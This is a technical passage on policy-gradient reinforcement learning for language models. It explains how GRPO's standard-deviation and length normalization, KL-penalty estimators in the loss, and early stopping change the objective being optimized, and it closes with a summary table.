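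In RLHF, where rewards are real numbers, GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards discards the scale of the differences between them. With two completions per prompt, the advantages are always 1 and −1 unless the rewards are equal. GRPO then makes an equally strong update however small the gap between the rewards is, as RAFT does and RLOO does not.

### Dividing by length adds a preference about length

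GRPO also divides each completion's sum of token terms by the number of tokens. With $|y|$ for the length and the baseline $b$ held fixed, the average update then raises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\frac{r(x,y) - b}{|y|}\right]$$

If $b$ is 0.25, a correct answer gets a weight of 0.0015 at 500 tokens and 0.00015 at 5,000. A wrong answer gets −0.0005 at 500 tokens and −0.00005 at 5,000. Training still favours any correct answer over any wrong one, but it also favours short correct answers over long ones and long wrong answers over short ones, even though the reward does not depend on length.

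Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified this bias and proposed Dr. GRPO, which removes both divisions. In their experiments, Dr. GRPO stopped wrong answers from growing longer during training and kept accuracy about the same. They argue that the length division may be partly responsible for the growing length of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers, which researchers had often taken as a sign that the model was learning to reflect on its work. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) supports this argument with a comparison of two forms of fine-tuning, in which the model trained on both correct and incorrect responses wrote longer answers than the one trained on correct responses alone. Some of the growth may still be useful, because hard problems can need long solutions.

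Liu and colleagues also found the division by length in several popular open-source implementations of PPO, some of which are older than GRPO, although PPO's published objective does not include it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where every training text has the same length and the divisor is therefore constant. As a result, two runs labelled "PPO" can optimize different objectives. Dividing every completion's loss by the same constant avoids the problem because it only rescales the learning rate.

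### Where the KL penalty goes

A training program can subtract the KL penalty from the reward or add it to the loss as a separate term. If the penalty is in the reward, the program computes each completion's log-ratio, $\ell = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$, and treats it as a constant, which gives the correct gradient on average.

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, examine what happens when programmers put an estimate of the KL divergence in the loss and let automatic differentiation compute the gradient. The policy affects the divergence both by determining which completions are sampled and by appearing inside the logarithm. Automatic differentiation accounts for only the second effect, so an accurate estimate of the divergence can have the wrong gradient.

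| Estimate in the loss | Formula | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | $\ell$ | Zero |
| Variance-reduced | $\ell + e^{-\ell} - 1$ | That of the reversed divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$ |
| Squared | $\tfrac{1}{2}\ell^2$ | Correct |

The plain estimate of the divergence is unbiased, but its gradient is the score function, which averages to zero, so the penalty only adds noise. The variance-reduced estimate, which GRPO uses, is also unbiased. Its restraining effect comes entirely from the term $e^{-\ell} - 1$, which averages to zero and is included to reduce noise. The squared estimate is biased but has the right gradient.

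GRPO combines the variance-reduced estimate with division by the standard deviation. The division makes the problem worse because it rescales the reward but not a penalty in the loss. *Predictable GRPO* (Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues, 2026) relies on a result by Vojnovic and Yun that the effective penalty coefficient is then $\beta$ times the standard deviation. As the policy becomes more certain, the standard deviation shrinks and the penalty has less influence.

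The example with rewards of 1 and 0, equal reference probabilities and $\beta = 1$ shows the combined effect. Setting the average update to zero gives the policy where each version settles.

| Version | Final probability of A |
|---|---|
| Penalty in the reward, or squared estimate in the loss | 0.731 |
| Variance-reduced estimate in the loss | 0.707 |
| Plain estimate in the loss | 1 |
| Correct penalty gradient, reward divided by standard deviation | 0.91 in groups of eight; 1 in very large groups |
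| Variance-reduced estimate, reward divided by standard deviation | 0.82 in groups of eight; 0.85 in very large groups |

A smaller $\beta$ widens some of these gaps. At $\beta = 0.1$, B has a probability of about 0.00005 at the correct optimum, but 0.048 with the variance-reduced estimate without the division. The reversed divergence heavily penalises a policy that gives very little probability to anything the reference model would write, so B keeps more probability despite its low reward.

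Separate penalties at each token cause another error in sequences. Each token changes the text that follows and hence the later divergence, and these penalties miss that effect even if each has the correct gradient for its own token. The penalty in the reward accounts for it, because a token's reward-to-go includes the penalties of all later tokens.

Tang and Munos tested the practical consequences by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems with a weak penalty. The correct gradient and the variance-reduced estimate gave almost the same reward at each distance from the reference model. The plain estimate did worst, as expected, because its penalty does not restrain the policy. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the KL divergence between them. These two models started far apart, and the correct gradient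 reduced the divergence steadily while the variance-reduced estimate made little progress. Accounting for later tokens helped further. The choice of estimate therefore matters little while the policy stays close to the reference model, but it could matter in long runs that move far from it.

None of this affects runs with $\beta = 0$, which are common with verifiable rewards. Dropping the penalty changes the objective and can be done with any update rule.

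### Limited training and ties between optima

Two update rules with the same optimum can still produce different models, because developers stop training long before the policy reaches that optimum. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, stopping early was desirable, since the gold score fell as the policy kept optimising the proxy. The released model therefore depends on how the update rule changed the policy up to that point. Clipping affects entropy and baselines affect exploration, so both influence which completions the policy still samples when training ends, although neither is part of the objective.

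Without a KL penalty, the optimization path also determines which of several equally good policies training reaches. Suppose a problem has exactly two correct solutions, and the starting policy gives them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1. Any policy that writes only correct solutions is optimal. If each completion has its own logit, the ordinary policy gradient raises each solution's logit in proportion to its current probability, so the ratio of their probabilities rises above two to one. Fine-tuning to convergence on correct samples from the starting policy would keep the ratio at two to one. A KL penalty with the starting policy as the reference model would also keep it there, however small $\beta$ is, because the closed-form solution multiplies the probabilities of completions with equal rewards by the same factor.

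When every answer to a prompt is wrong, GRPO's update for that prompt is zero, while a rule with a fixed baseline above zero makes those answers less likely. Neither rule has a correct answer to reinforce. Davis and Recht point out that if neither the starting model nor the developer can produce correct answers, refining the policy gradient will not help.

### Which choices change the goal

A choice doesn't change the goal if the average update is still the gradient of the objective, up to a positive factor that is the same for every prompt and completion. The table applies this test, assuming on-policy training in every row except the one on old completions.

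| Choice | Effect on the average update | Effect on the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline that does not depend on the completion | None | None |
| Group mean as baseline, with equal group sizes | Constant factor of $(G-1)/G$ | None |
| Reward-to-go instead of total reward | None | None |
| Dividing every completion's loss by one constant | Constant factor | None |
| KL penalty in the reward | Correct gradient | None |
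| Dividing by the group's standard deviation | Different factor for each prompt | More weight on very easy and very hard prompts; weaker KL penalty if it is in the loss |
| Dividing by the completion's length | Different factor for each completion | Prefers short correct answers and long wrong ones |
| Plain KL estimate in the loss | Penalty averages to zero | Removes the penalty |
| Variance-reduced KL estimate in the loss | Gradient of the reversed divergence | Replaces the penalty with a different one |
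| Clipping, an inaccurate critic with $\lambda < 1$, or old completions | Bias that changes during training | No fixed new goal, but training can stall or settle elsewhere |

The biases in the last row shrink when the program takes fewer steps per batch, trains the critic better or refreshes the sampling policy more often. More data and smaller steps do not remove the effects of dividing by length or using the wrong KL gradient, because in both cases the average update optimizes a different objective. Larger groups strengthen the reweighting caused by dividing by the standard deviation.
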